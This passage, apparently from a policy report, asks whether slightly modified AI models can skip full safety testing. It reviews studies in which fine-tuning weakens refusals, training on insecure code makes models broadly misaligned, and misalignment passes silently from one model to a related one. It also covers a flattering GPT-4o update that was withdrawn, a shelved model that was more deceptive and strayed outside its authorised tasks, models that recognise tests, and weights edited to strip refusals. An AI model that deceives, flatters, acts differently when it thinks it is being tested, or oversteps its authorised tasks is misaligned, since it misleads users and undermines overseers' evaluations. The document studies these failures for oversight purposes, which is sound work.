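The smallest Qwen model mostly became less compliant, perhaps because the training had damaged it overall. A developer who had studied only one of these models, or tested only in English, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

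Automatic classifiers may overstate how much harm fine-tuning causes. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-weight model on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2 per cent of its Korean answers to harmful requests before the training and 17.9 per cent afterwards, with no detected change in English. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which model had written which answer, also found a rise, but it was only about 40 to 75 per cent as large. Removing the Korean examples from the training data did not prevent the rise.

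### Distance does not predict harm

Nikkumbh and colleagues also tested directly whether the size of a weight change explains its effect. They added random changes to the original model, matching the size of the fine-tuning changes in each part of the network. The Korean rate rose by 0.3 points in one trial and fell by 0.3 in another, and they could not distinguish either result from no change. The real fine-tuning had raised it by 14.1 points in the comparable run. Two candidates could therefore be equally far from the reference even though only one has kept its refusals intact.

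Public models are similarly hard to predict. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared 20 models from a public repository with their official instruction-tuned relatives. They averaged four scores: resistance to harmful requests, resistance to requests for hacking help, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability. They also measured relative drift in one part of one layer.

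A coding model with a drift of 1.9 per cent in a single layer lost 13.8 points overall, while a Russian developer's general assistant with a drift of 2.4 per cent gained 3.0. A model trained to use software tools drifted by only 0.1 per cent and lost less than a point overall, but its score for answering harmless questions fell by nearly 30 points and its resistance to harmful requests rose by 18. Single-layer drift is a crude measure, and a full comparison of the weights might do better, but researchers would still need to explain why random changes of the same size had no effect.

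Distance between activations can mislead in the same way. In the two Llama models that Hawkins and colleagues tested, compliance with harmful requests rose most when the internal boundary between harmful and harmless requests shifted least.

### Flawed code and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on narrow data can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, so a model trained further only on contracts may change in more than how it handles contracts. In a paper published in February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers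 call this effect emergent misalignment.

The controls show that code itself was not the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The two sets of insecure code taught the same skill, but only one showed an assistant harming an unsuspecting user. By analogy, a collection of contracts with hidden clauses that cheat the client would be riskier training data than an equally narrow collection of honest ones.

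Other researchers have repeated the experiment with mixed results. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families tested, including GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirms the effect in GPT-4o. The effect was strongest on a test of deception, where the model did 23 points worse. But of the 12 open models also tested, only two, both very large, showed the effect in each of two runs.

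*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. This may partly be because they had more room to decline, but it is still a problem for the similarity argument, which relies on the reference model's good results.

Later work has found several conditions that affect how much misalignment appears:

- **Amount of training.** *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment mostly increases as the model fits the narrow training data more closely.
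- **Earlier training.** In a small artificial setup, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment from one hard task spread more widely if pretraining had included more of the misaligned version of the data. An easy task showed little such effect.
- **Format.** Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average.
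- **Length of answers.** Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after just 40 good examples, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the good answers were as short as the bad ones.

A description such as "fine-tuned on financial advice" leaves out the format and length of the training answers, because nobody would normally record them as a safety matter, but both can change the result.

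Li and colleagues argue that the effect is at least predictable. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and data, closer prompts tended to get worse answers after the training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure probably overstates the relationship, since they averaged prompts in groups and chose the best layer for each model. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator should begin with prompts that resemble the candidate's training data.

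Standard tests may miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour appeared aligned on the usual questions, whatever the proportions, but became misaligned when the prompt mentioned coding. The effect was stronger in models that had seen more insecure code. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests can also miss the problem. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of it on a standard set of such requests, because these models mainly give harmful answers to innocent questions.

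Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, links it to an internal feature associated with morally questionable characters. If every case involved that feature, a regulator could check every candidate model for it. But Li and colleagues found that the internal changes caused by training on insecure code and on bad medical advice had almost nothing in common in one model. Removing the insecure-code change from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

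### Traits that pass between related models

A careful reader could find the flaws in the insecure code, but would find nothing in the training data that Cloud, Le and colleagues described in July 2025. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the lists, and this copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. They called this effect subliminal learning.

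Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of aligned teachers.

The effect mostly depended on a shared origin. A student based on Qwen did not pick up traits from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher. Cloud and colleagues offer a partial mathematical explanation. Let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, starting from weights the two models share. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

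student's change ≈ αJᵀJd

Here α is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

d · αJᵀJd = α‖Jd‖²

This cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models started from different weights, their outputs would also differ for other reasons, and the result would no longer hold. The proof covers only a small step, so it does not show how strongly a trait will pass to the student over a whole training run.

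*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that others have found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models, but attributes it to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. That would make the problem narrower, but it would still matter because developers often use LoRA. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits transfer together, so checking only for the teacher's exact trait might not be enough.

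Developers often train one model on text from another in the same family. Suppose the developer trained the contract model on sample contracts written by an experimental version of its own model, and lawyers read every contract and found no fault. If the experimental version had a hidden tendency to deceive, the contract model could still acquire it because the two models share an origin, which is the same fact the developer cites as reassurance. Text from an unrelated company's model would carry less of this risk.

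### One update withdrawn and one model shelved

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it had already updated several times. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI said in early May that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements looked good. None of its release tests measured flattery. OpenAI thought the likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

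Running all the existing tests would not have caught this either. The case is therefore a stronger argument against assuming that a familiar model's propensities will stay the same than against lighter review. It also shows the value of the testers' impressions, which a developer might be tempted to skip for a routine update.

Testing revealed problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to OpenAI's already released GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model shortly before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

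GPT-6.1 may not have been a small change, since a version number does not show how much training separates two models. But if a regulator had exempted it from the alignment tests because it belonged to a tested series, OpenAI would have skipped the tests that stopped its release.

### What a small change usually leaves alone

Most of these experiments were designed to find problems, and many fine-tuned models do not develop them. Eleven of the 20 that Han and Takahashi examined had overall scores within four points of the original, though opposite changes can cancel out in an average, as they did for the tool-using model. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that the service has built-in safeguards.

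Small changes also remove safeguards much more easily than they add ability. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may already contain that information, so training it on a few examples can be enough to make it answer. Teaching a model chemistry that wasn't in its training data generally takes far more data. All 12 of the smaller models in Han and Takahashi's comparison scored lower than the originals on general knowledge and reasoning, by more than nine points on average.

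This supports the claim that a lightly fine-tuned model is no more capable than its reference, as long as the training data doesn't cover dangerous subjects. There are exceptions. In early 2025, the developers of a model called s1 roughly doubled a Qwen model's score on a difficult maths competition by training it on 1,000 worked examples. The Qwen model presumably had most of the ability already, but a regulator concerned with what a model can do in practice would still have to count the gain. Narrow skills can also improve while general ability falls. When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained their model to summarise news, its summaries improved but its general score dropped.

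For the contract model, then, the developer has a fairly good case for repeating only a few of the tests on biology and hacking.

### Proving a limit on an update

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to guarantee in advance that an update cannot do certain kinds of damage. The method calculates a range for each weight such that every model within those ranges meets a stated standard. The developer can then train on any data by any method, as long as any weight that ends up outside its range is moved back to the nearest limit.

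The calculation tracks how the permitted weight ranges affect the result at each layer of the network. Suppose a model multiplies an input of 3 by a weight, and its answer is right if the result is above 2.5. If the weight can lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the result lies between 2.7 and 3.3, so every permitted model gets this input right. If a second layer multiplies that result by another weight from 0.9 to 1.1, the result can fall to 2.43, and the guarantee fails unless the developer narrows the ranges. Real networks have many layers, and the method overestimates how much the result can vary, so the developer may have to make the ranges too narrow for the model to learn anything new.

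The standard in their experiments is average accuracy on a particular task. Because the researchers can test only a sample of inputs, they add a margin for chance. For a guarantee that the error rate is at most δ, with a probability β of being wrong, the worst-case error on N independent examples must be no more than:

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 10,000 examples and a 5 per cent risk of being wrong, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points.

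Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, on the last layer of an image classifier, and on single-layer classifiers for hate speech and sentiment. The text classifiers took their input from large language models whose weights stayed frozen. The guarantees were useful but covered only the small trained part.

So the method cannot yet guarantee that a large chatbot will keep refusing dangerous requests after fine-tuning. Even if it could, a guarantee about average accuracy would allow rare, serious failures. The method is better suited to the small filters that developers place around a model. For example, a developer could update a filter for new slang and prove that it still catches a stated share of the old material, provided that future requests resemble the test sample.

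### Checking where a model came from

A regulator also needs to know whether the candidate model descends from the reference model. Developers keep training records, but a regulator with access to both models' weights can check for itself.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to test whether two models were trained independently. Training starts from random weights, so the 500th unit in one model has no special connection with the 500th unit in a separately trained model. In a fine-tuned copy, the 500th unit usually still matches the 500th unit in the original. The evaluator measures how well two models' units match in their original order, then shuffles one model's units many times and measures again. If the models are independent, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the original order will match better than all of 999 shuffles. A developer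 who wanted to hide a model's origin could rearrange its units without changing its answers, so the researchers also designed a test that looks for matching units first.

An evaluator without access to the weights can compare outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena check whether the candidate agrees with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of those the test identified as descendants really were, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the descendants. This accuracy is enough to raise suspicion but not to settle a legal dispute.

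A new model can be unsafe even if it is proven to descend from an evaluated one. For example, people publish "abliterated" models, whose weights they have edited to remove refusals, and most of these would easily pass a lineage test. A test on the weights also cannot show whether the new training data came from a misaligned related model.

It also matters which version of a model the new one was built from. Meta released Llama 3.2 both as a raw pretrained model and as an instruction-tuned version with safety training. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, the two differ by 18.3 per cent. Two of the fine-tuned models also differ from the instruction-tuned version by 18.3 per cent, which suggests that their makers started from the raw model. If so, they never had Meta's safety training. One of them did 14 points worse than the instruction-tuned version at resisting harmful requests,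 even though its makers had trained it on content-safety data. A developer could truthfully tell a regulator that such a model came from Llama 3.2, and the regulator could wrongly assume that it had inherited the safety training.

### What compute can measure

The European Commission's one-third threshold measures only the compute used to modify a model, so a modification can fall far below it and still make the model less safe. The Portuguese version of Gemma 3 was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. If these averaged 300 tokens, the run used 300,000 tokens, compared with the 4 trillion Google used for pretraining. The fine-tuning would then have taken about one 13-millionth of the original compute, yet the model complied with harmful requests in Portuguese four times as often as before.

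Lowering the threshold would not help much. A limit low enough to include that run would also include the contract model and almost every other fine-tuned model, however harmless. No limit can separate runs that use the same amount of compute, and training on insecure code takes as much compute as training on secure code of the same length. Fraser and colleagues got different results by changing only the random seed. When Hawkins and colleagues reduced the strength of the added weights but kept the same data and number of training steps, the smaller Gemma model trained in Portuguese fulfilled 37 per cent of unsafe English requests instead of 72 per cent.

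Compute is a better guide to a model's abilities, because a developer can rarely add broad new knowledge without a lot of training. A large training run is therefore a good reason to repeat the capability tests, and a small one is some evidence that most of the old results still hold. The Commission can also defend the threshold as a way to decide which companies take on a provider's duties, since it could hardly supervise every firm that fine-tunes a model. But a firm below the threshold knows only that it probably isn't a provider, and it still has to check whether its model refuses the requests that the original refused.

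## Comparing internals to find what changed

In model diffing, an evaluator compares the internals of two models to get a list of features that differ, such as activation patterns for legal jargon or for refusing a request. By contrast, training compute, distance between weights and CKA each reduce the difference to a single number.

A developer who presents a similarity score of 0.99 is asking the regulator to infer that the candidate is safe, and if that inference is wrong, a dangerous change goes untested. A list of differences is less risky when the evaluator uses it only to decide where to look. A false entry wastes some of the evaluator's time, and a missing entry does little harm as long as the regulator hasn't dropped any tests because of the list.

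Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken comparing models' internals to software development, where programmers review the changed lines instead of rereading the whole program. Programmers' tools show every changed line in a readable form, but fine-tuning can change billions of weights at once, and researchers have to work out what those changes mean.

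### One dictionary for two models

Many researchers think that a model represents each concept as a direction among its activations, and that only a few concepts are active at a time. A crosscoder uses this idea to describe two models with a single dictionary of features. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator runs the same text through both models and records the activations at one layer of each.
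2. An encoder turns each pair of activations into one list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds each model's activations from that list. Every feature has two directions, one per model, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the strengths.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones, while keeping few features active.
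5. The evaluator sorts the features by comparing the lengths of their two directions.

If a feature's direction has length ‖d_R‖ in the reference and ‖d_C‖ in the candidate, the usual score is:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_C‖ − ‖d_R‖) / max(‖d_C‖, ‖d_R‖))

A feature with equal lengths in both models scores 0.5 and counts as shared. One with a length of 4 in the candidate and 0.2 in the reference scores 0.975, so it appears to belong to the candidate alone. To find out what it does, the evaluator reads the passages that activate it most. The evaluator can also strengthen or weaken it while the model writes, a technique called steering, and see what changes.

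### Differences that were not there

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues used crosscoders to compare Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them were not.

The errors came from how the standard crosscoder limits the number of features it uses. Its training penalty grows with the length of a feature's direction in each model. If a feature matters only slightly to the original model, shrinking its direction there to zero can reduce the penalty more than it hurts accuracy, so the feature seems to be missing from a model that has it. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept differently in each model, with a "chat-only" feature for the chat model and a combination of other features for the original.

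To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated the ratio between each suspect feature's strength in the two models' activations. A ratio near 0 meant that only the chat model had the feature, and a ratio near 1 meant that both models had it. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which drops the penalty and keeps only the most active features in each batch of text. Most of the features it listed as chat-only were genuine, including features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40 per cent were active mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's, where Cao and colleagues also found the signs of weakened refusals.

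The better crosscoder also ranked the features usefully, which matters to an evaluator who has time to check only the top of the list. Minder and colleagues added chat features to the original model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the half of the features ranked most chat-specific closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions for the first few words of an answer, while adding the other half closed 6 per cent. The standard crosscoder's ranking did not show which features were important.

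Even a good dictionary leaves a lot out. Using all its features closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole answers, while using only the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary had failed to rebuild closed slightly more. A list of features would therefore miss a large part of the difference in behaviour. The method also can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. For the contract model, the first could be a new ability and the second could be one that evaluators had already tested.

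### Reading the difference directly

A simpler method does without the dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues describe it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025):

1. Run 10,000 random web texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through the original model and the fine-tuned one.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, and average over all the texts.
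3. Turn the average difference into words by inserting it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat whatever token it is given.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates what the training added.

For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

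The researchers tried the method on 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts or giving bad medical advice. They gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could also send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad purpose for 91 per cent of the fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The success rates for describing the purpose in detail were 30 and 1 per cent, respectively.

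One of the 33 was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning from lists of numbers. The agent identified the preference from the activation differences without asking the model anything. This is the best example of internal evidence revealing something that a review of the training data could not, but it involves only one model and a harmless trait.

The traces are also easy to remove. Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the training data weakened them substantially, and the agents mostly failed when the two were mixed in equal amounts. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat model left little or no trace. Developers often mix in general data for good reasons, such as preserving what a model learned earlier, so finding no trace is weak evidence that nothing important changed.

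If the developer trained the contract model only on contracts, the comparison would probably produce a clear list of legal terms. The evaluator would already know about those and would be looking for other changes. But in these experiments the narrow subject stood out even against all of a model's earlier chat training, so it might also hide a fainter change that matters more.

### Models with different origins

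Subtracting one model's activations from another's makes sense only if their axes correspond, as they do in a model and its fine-tuned copy. A crosscoder doesn't need matching axes, because it learns separate directions for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use a crosscoder on models with different designs. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen.

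An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features because they help reconstruct the activations of both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the feature dictionary for each model and blocked the other model from using it. In an artificial test where the true differences were known, this method found more of them but generally also produced more false ones. They consider this a good trade-off in a safety audit, since an evaluator can check a false alarm but not a difference the method missed.

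Researchers found a feature in Qwen that controlled whether the model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Earlier research had led them to expect political features, but not the feature they found in GPT-OSS-20B that made it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. When they weakened this feature, the model attempted the text but made up most of the words. Strengthening it led the model to cite copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

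Most of the features on their lists did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Five per cent of the dictionary's 131,072 features is about 6,500, far too many to check by hand, so they used automatically written descriptions to pick out the potentially concerning ones and then tested those by steering. This is sensible, but it would miss a dangerous feature whose description sounded harmless. The results also varied between training runs. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features, such as one about Taiwan, in two or three.

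Other researchers have had similar trouble. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model are hard to interpret because they tend to be active on a lot of text and mix several meanings. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The crosscoder accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in activations, and the paper concludes that the method still needs significant work before it suits such different designs.

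Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their version can work poorly even when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, so an evaluator has to choose a method that suits the pair.

### Differences in what the models write

Both methods require activations from the two models being compared. A developer comparing two of its own models has them, but a developer using a competitor's model as the reference usually doesn't. EU device law deals with a similar problem by requiring a contract for access to the competitor's technical file. Outside evaluators often get no internal access.

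Comparing two models' answers automatically needs much less than comparing their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model noted how each pair of answers differed. A program then grouped the notes and summarised each group as a claim, such as "model A uses more tables". Another language model checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

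The method revealed changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. Neither change is dangerous, but the method found them without anyone having to suspect them first. It also found harmful advice from a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although the model gave such advice in response to only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts, or in about 17 answers.

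Kempf and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version that passes the answers through a third model and compares which of that model's features they activate. It did about as well as the simple one. Neither version used the internals of the models being compared, so this result does not show that internal access is useless. Both versions missed the planted behaviour in a model that had learned to assume that its user was female. The model never expressed this assumption in its answers to these prompts, and Kempf and colleagues think that internal access could plausibly have revealed it.

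Two other projects make such reports more trustworthy. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) proposes differences from one set of prompts and tests them statistically on another, which guards against patterns that arose by chance. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* lets an AI agent write its own prompts, since a fixed set may miss rare behaviour. It also checks whether the agent reports no differences when given two identical models, a test any regulator could copy.

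### What developers have found in their own models

In several system cards, Anthropic has compared models' internals, mostly between earlier and later versions of one model during training. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers ranked features by how much more active they had become on tests of misbehaviour. Several of the top ten related to fake or fictional content, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests.

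They then suppressed such features to see whether recognising a test affected behaviour. In 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, Sonnet 4.5 never did so without this intervention, and it said in more than 80 per cent of them that it might be in a test. With some of the features suppressed, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 per cent, while suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent. Comparing behaviour alone would therefore have shown a fall from about 11 per cent to zero, some of which may have come from Sonnet 4.5 recognising the test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* notes that this does not suggest the model was secretly misaligned. Suppressing features may also have damaged its reasoning.

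Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers changed the scores to:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

With α = 1, a token that the new model scores 2 points higher than the old one ends up 4 points above the old model's score. The amplified model's output referred to being tested more often and earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5's output had not. Amplification could help evaluators find behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test, and it needs only the models' output scores, not their activations.

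Later cards show how hard a list can be to interpret. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that features for storytelling had become more active on tests of blackmail and sabotage, while some features for harmful content had become less active. It said the significance was unclear, and suggested that the model might increasingly be treating the scenarios as fiction. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic found nothing particularly concerning. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers inspected by hand only the features that changed most, so this check would have missed a small change in an important feature. In all three cases, Anthropic made these comparisons in addition to its behavioural tests.

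The Opus 4.5 card includes an outside comparison of behaviour, in which AISI spent eight days testing an early version of the model against Sonnet 4.5. The newer model mentioned being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but it was slightly better at telling tests from real use when asked. These two measures of test awareness moved in opposite directions, and comparing the models' internals might have helped explain why.

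### Is an incomplete list better than none?

None of these methods can prove that its list of differences is complete. Kempf and colleagues note that their evaluation covers only the differences a method reports, not those it misses. A crosscoder usually covers one layer, and it can learn only features that are active in the text it was trained on. If a feature responds only to questions about a rare pathogen, ordinary web pages and chats may never activate it.

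A supporter of model diffing can reply that evaluators never have time to test everything, so even an incomplete list is better than choosing what to test at random. Suppose a change has made the candidate dangerous in one of 1,000 areas, and the evaluators can examine 20. If they choose at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding the dangerous area. If diffing gives them a list of 100 areas that includes it 60 per cent of the time, examining 20 from the list raises their chance to 12 per cent. If the list includes it only 10 per cent of the time, their chance is 2 per cent, the same as choosing at random, and if the list includes it less often than that, they would do better to ignore the list.

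But evaluators already concentrate on weapons, hacking and deception rather than choosing at random. Li and colleagues' results also suggest starting with prompts that resemble the new training data. A list has to improve on these approaches by enough to justify the time it takes to produce and check.

The experiment with 33 fine-tuned models is the closest anyone has come to testing whether comparing internals can reveal what changed, and the result supports the idea. An agent given the activation differences did more than twice as well as one without them, using a tenth as many prompts. However, its task was to identify the purpose of the training, not to find a danger, and the training had left unusually clear traces in the models. There is no comparable evidence for a broad update to a commercial model.

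A better test would give two teams of evaluators the same pairs of models and the same number of hours, but give only one team the list of differences. Some pairs would contain a planted problem, with enough unrelated training data to hide the obvious traces. Others would be identical or differ harmlessly, so that false alarms counted against the list. Past failures could also be used as tests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing might have flagged the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. If OpenAI has kept the weights of both versions, it could compare them and publish how high the flattery ranks on the list.

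## Conditions under which a lighter review could be defended

A regulator needs to know how often a similarity score has been wrong before accepting it in place of some tests. That requires a large record of pairs of models in which both were fully tested, and nobody has one yet.

### What a similarity score would have to get right

Suppose researchers collect 300 pairs of models, and full evaluations find that the candidate is more dangerous than its reference in 20 of them. The researchers use the score to clear 250 candidates for lighter review, including two of those 20. Only 0.8 per cent of the cleared candidates are more dangerous than their references, but 10 per cent of the more dangerous candidates have been missed. With only 20 such pairs, the true miss rate could be as high as 28 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). The misses would be hard to see in a correlation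 between score and risk, because it would depend mostly on the other 280 pairs.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, show that a good average can hide frequent failures. They trained models to detect made-up answers using 36 recipes, each a combination of base model, data and training procedure. They ran each recipe 59 times with different random seeds and required an accuracy of at least 0.70. The average met this threshold for 27 recipes, but in 15 of those, more than one run in ten fell short. One recipe averaged 0.88 even though 12 of its 59 runs failed, several of them doing little better than guessing.

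Choi and colleagues count failures instead. If no run fails, the number of runs needed to show that the failure rate is at most ε, with a risk δ of being wrong, is:

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

That gives 59 runs when both figures are 5 per cent, and 459 when both are 1 per cent. The formula also works for a similarity score if each dangerous pair counts as one run. To show a miss rate of at most 5 per cent, researchers would need 59 dangerous pairs, and the score would have to flag all of them. If one pair in 20 is dangerous, they would have to evaluate about 1,180 candidates. At 20 business days each, the period that the European code considers appropriate, a single team would need more than 90 years.

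Researchers could do this much faster by deliberately creating dangerous candidates, such as small open models trained on insecure code, and testing them automatically. The record would then cover only dangers that people know how to create and that automated tests can find.

A score also has to work for kinds of change that are not in the record. One recipe that Choi and colleagues tested had no failures in 59 runs on questions and answers but failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues. Researchers should therefore hold back whole methods of modification and whole model families, and use them to validate the score. *N-GLARE* (2025) derives a safety score from a model's activations and checks it on versions trained towards safe or harmful answers. Harmless training that happened to weaken refusals would be a harder test, and one closer to what a regulator will see.

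### A protocol that nobody seems to have completed

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to validate a different kind of shortcut. Instead of comparing the two models, a regulator would measure the modification itself, by its cost, compute, data or strength, and use that to predict how much the model's behaviour has changed. Their protocol, for one method of modification at a time, has five steps:

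1. Choose the measures that describe the modification.
2. Design experiments that vary those measures systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to several models.
4. Measure how far each altered model's capability profile has moved from the original's.
5. If the measures predict that distance well enough, set a threshold for them.

For quantisation, the measures would be the number of bits and the rounding scheme. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest concentrating on a few popular methods, since nobody could test every method. But their protocol measures only capabilities, so even a successful study would not show whether a modified model still refuses dangerous requests.

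No published study appears to have completed all five steps for fine-tuning or quantisation. The closest is *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026), which alters models' weights by varying amounts in two opposite directions. Large changes in one direction reduced factual knowledge, language understanding and deduction, while moderate changes in the other often preserved or slightly improved factual performance. Small Llama models changed sharply, but a larger Qwen model was fairly stable. A single threshold for the strength of a change would therefore have been wrong for some of these models.

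Singh and Felicio's studies of compressed models cover far more altered copies, but they counted changed answers and did not measure capability profiles or dangerous behaviour.

### Who should have to test again

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, ask when a company that modifies a general-purpose model should take on a provider's duties under the AI Act. They reject requiring comprehensive tests after every fine-tune, which would suit the Act's focus on risk but overburden small companies. They also reject relying only on the one-third compute threshold, which would be clear and cheap but would miss small changes with large effects.

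Their hybrid test keeps the threshold and adds a "consequence scan", in which the company works out how the modified model could do harm. The scan comes from an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and detectability. A company normally becomes a provider if it crosses the compute threshold or if the scan finds a major risk. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would pass the scan, while connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency would not. Neither connection involves training, so a compute threshold cannot distinguish them.

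The scan is less convincing as a reason to skip tests. Hacker and Holweg expect well-curated industrial data to raise few concerns, but training on ordinary harmless data has weakened refusals in several experiments, and a model has become misaligned after training on lists of numbers. Someone trying to predict these effects by reading the training data would probably miss both. Hacker and Holweg would also treat a modification as minor if it reduces several risks and increases only one that matters less to the model's purpose. By that reasoning, a change that makes a contract model invent fewer court cases could count as minor even if it also makes the model more likely to write malware.

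CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) covers high-risk systems such as medical software and tools that rank job applicants. CERRE is a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, and Apple and Microsoft were among those that supported or commented on the series. CERRE wants the AI Office to publish criteria and lists of examples showing which changes require a new assessment, whether to the model, the safeguards, the surrounding system or the people overseeing it. *Update Opacity* (2026) classifies changes similarly and includes new patient groups and relabelled data.

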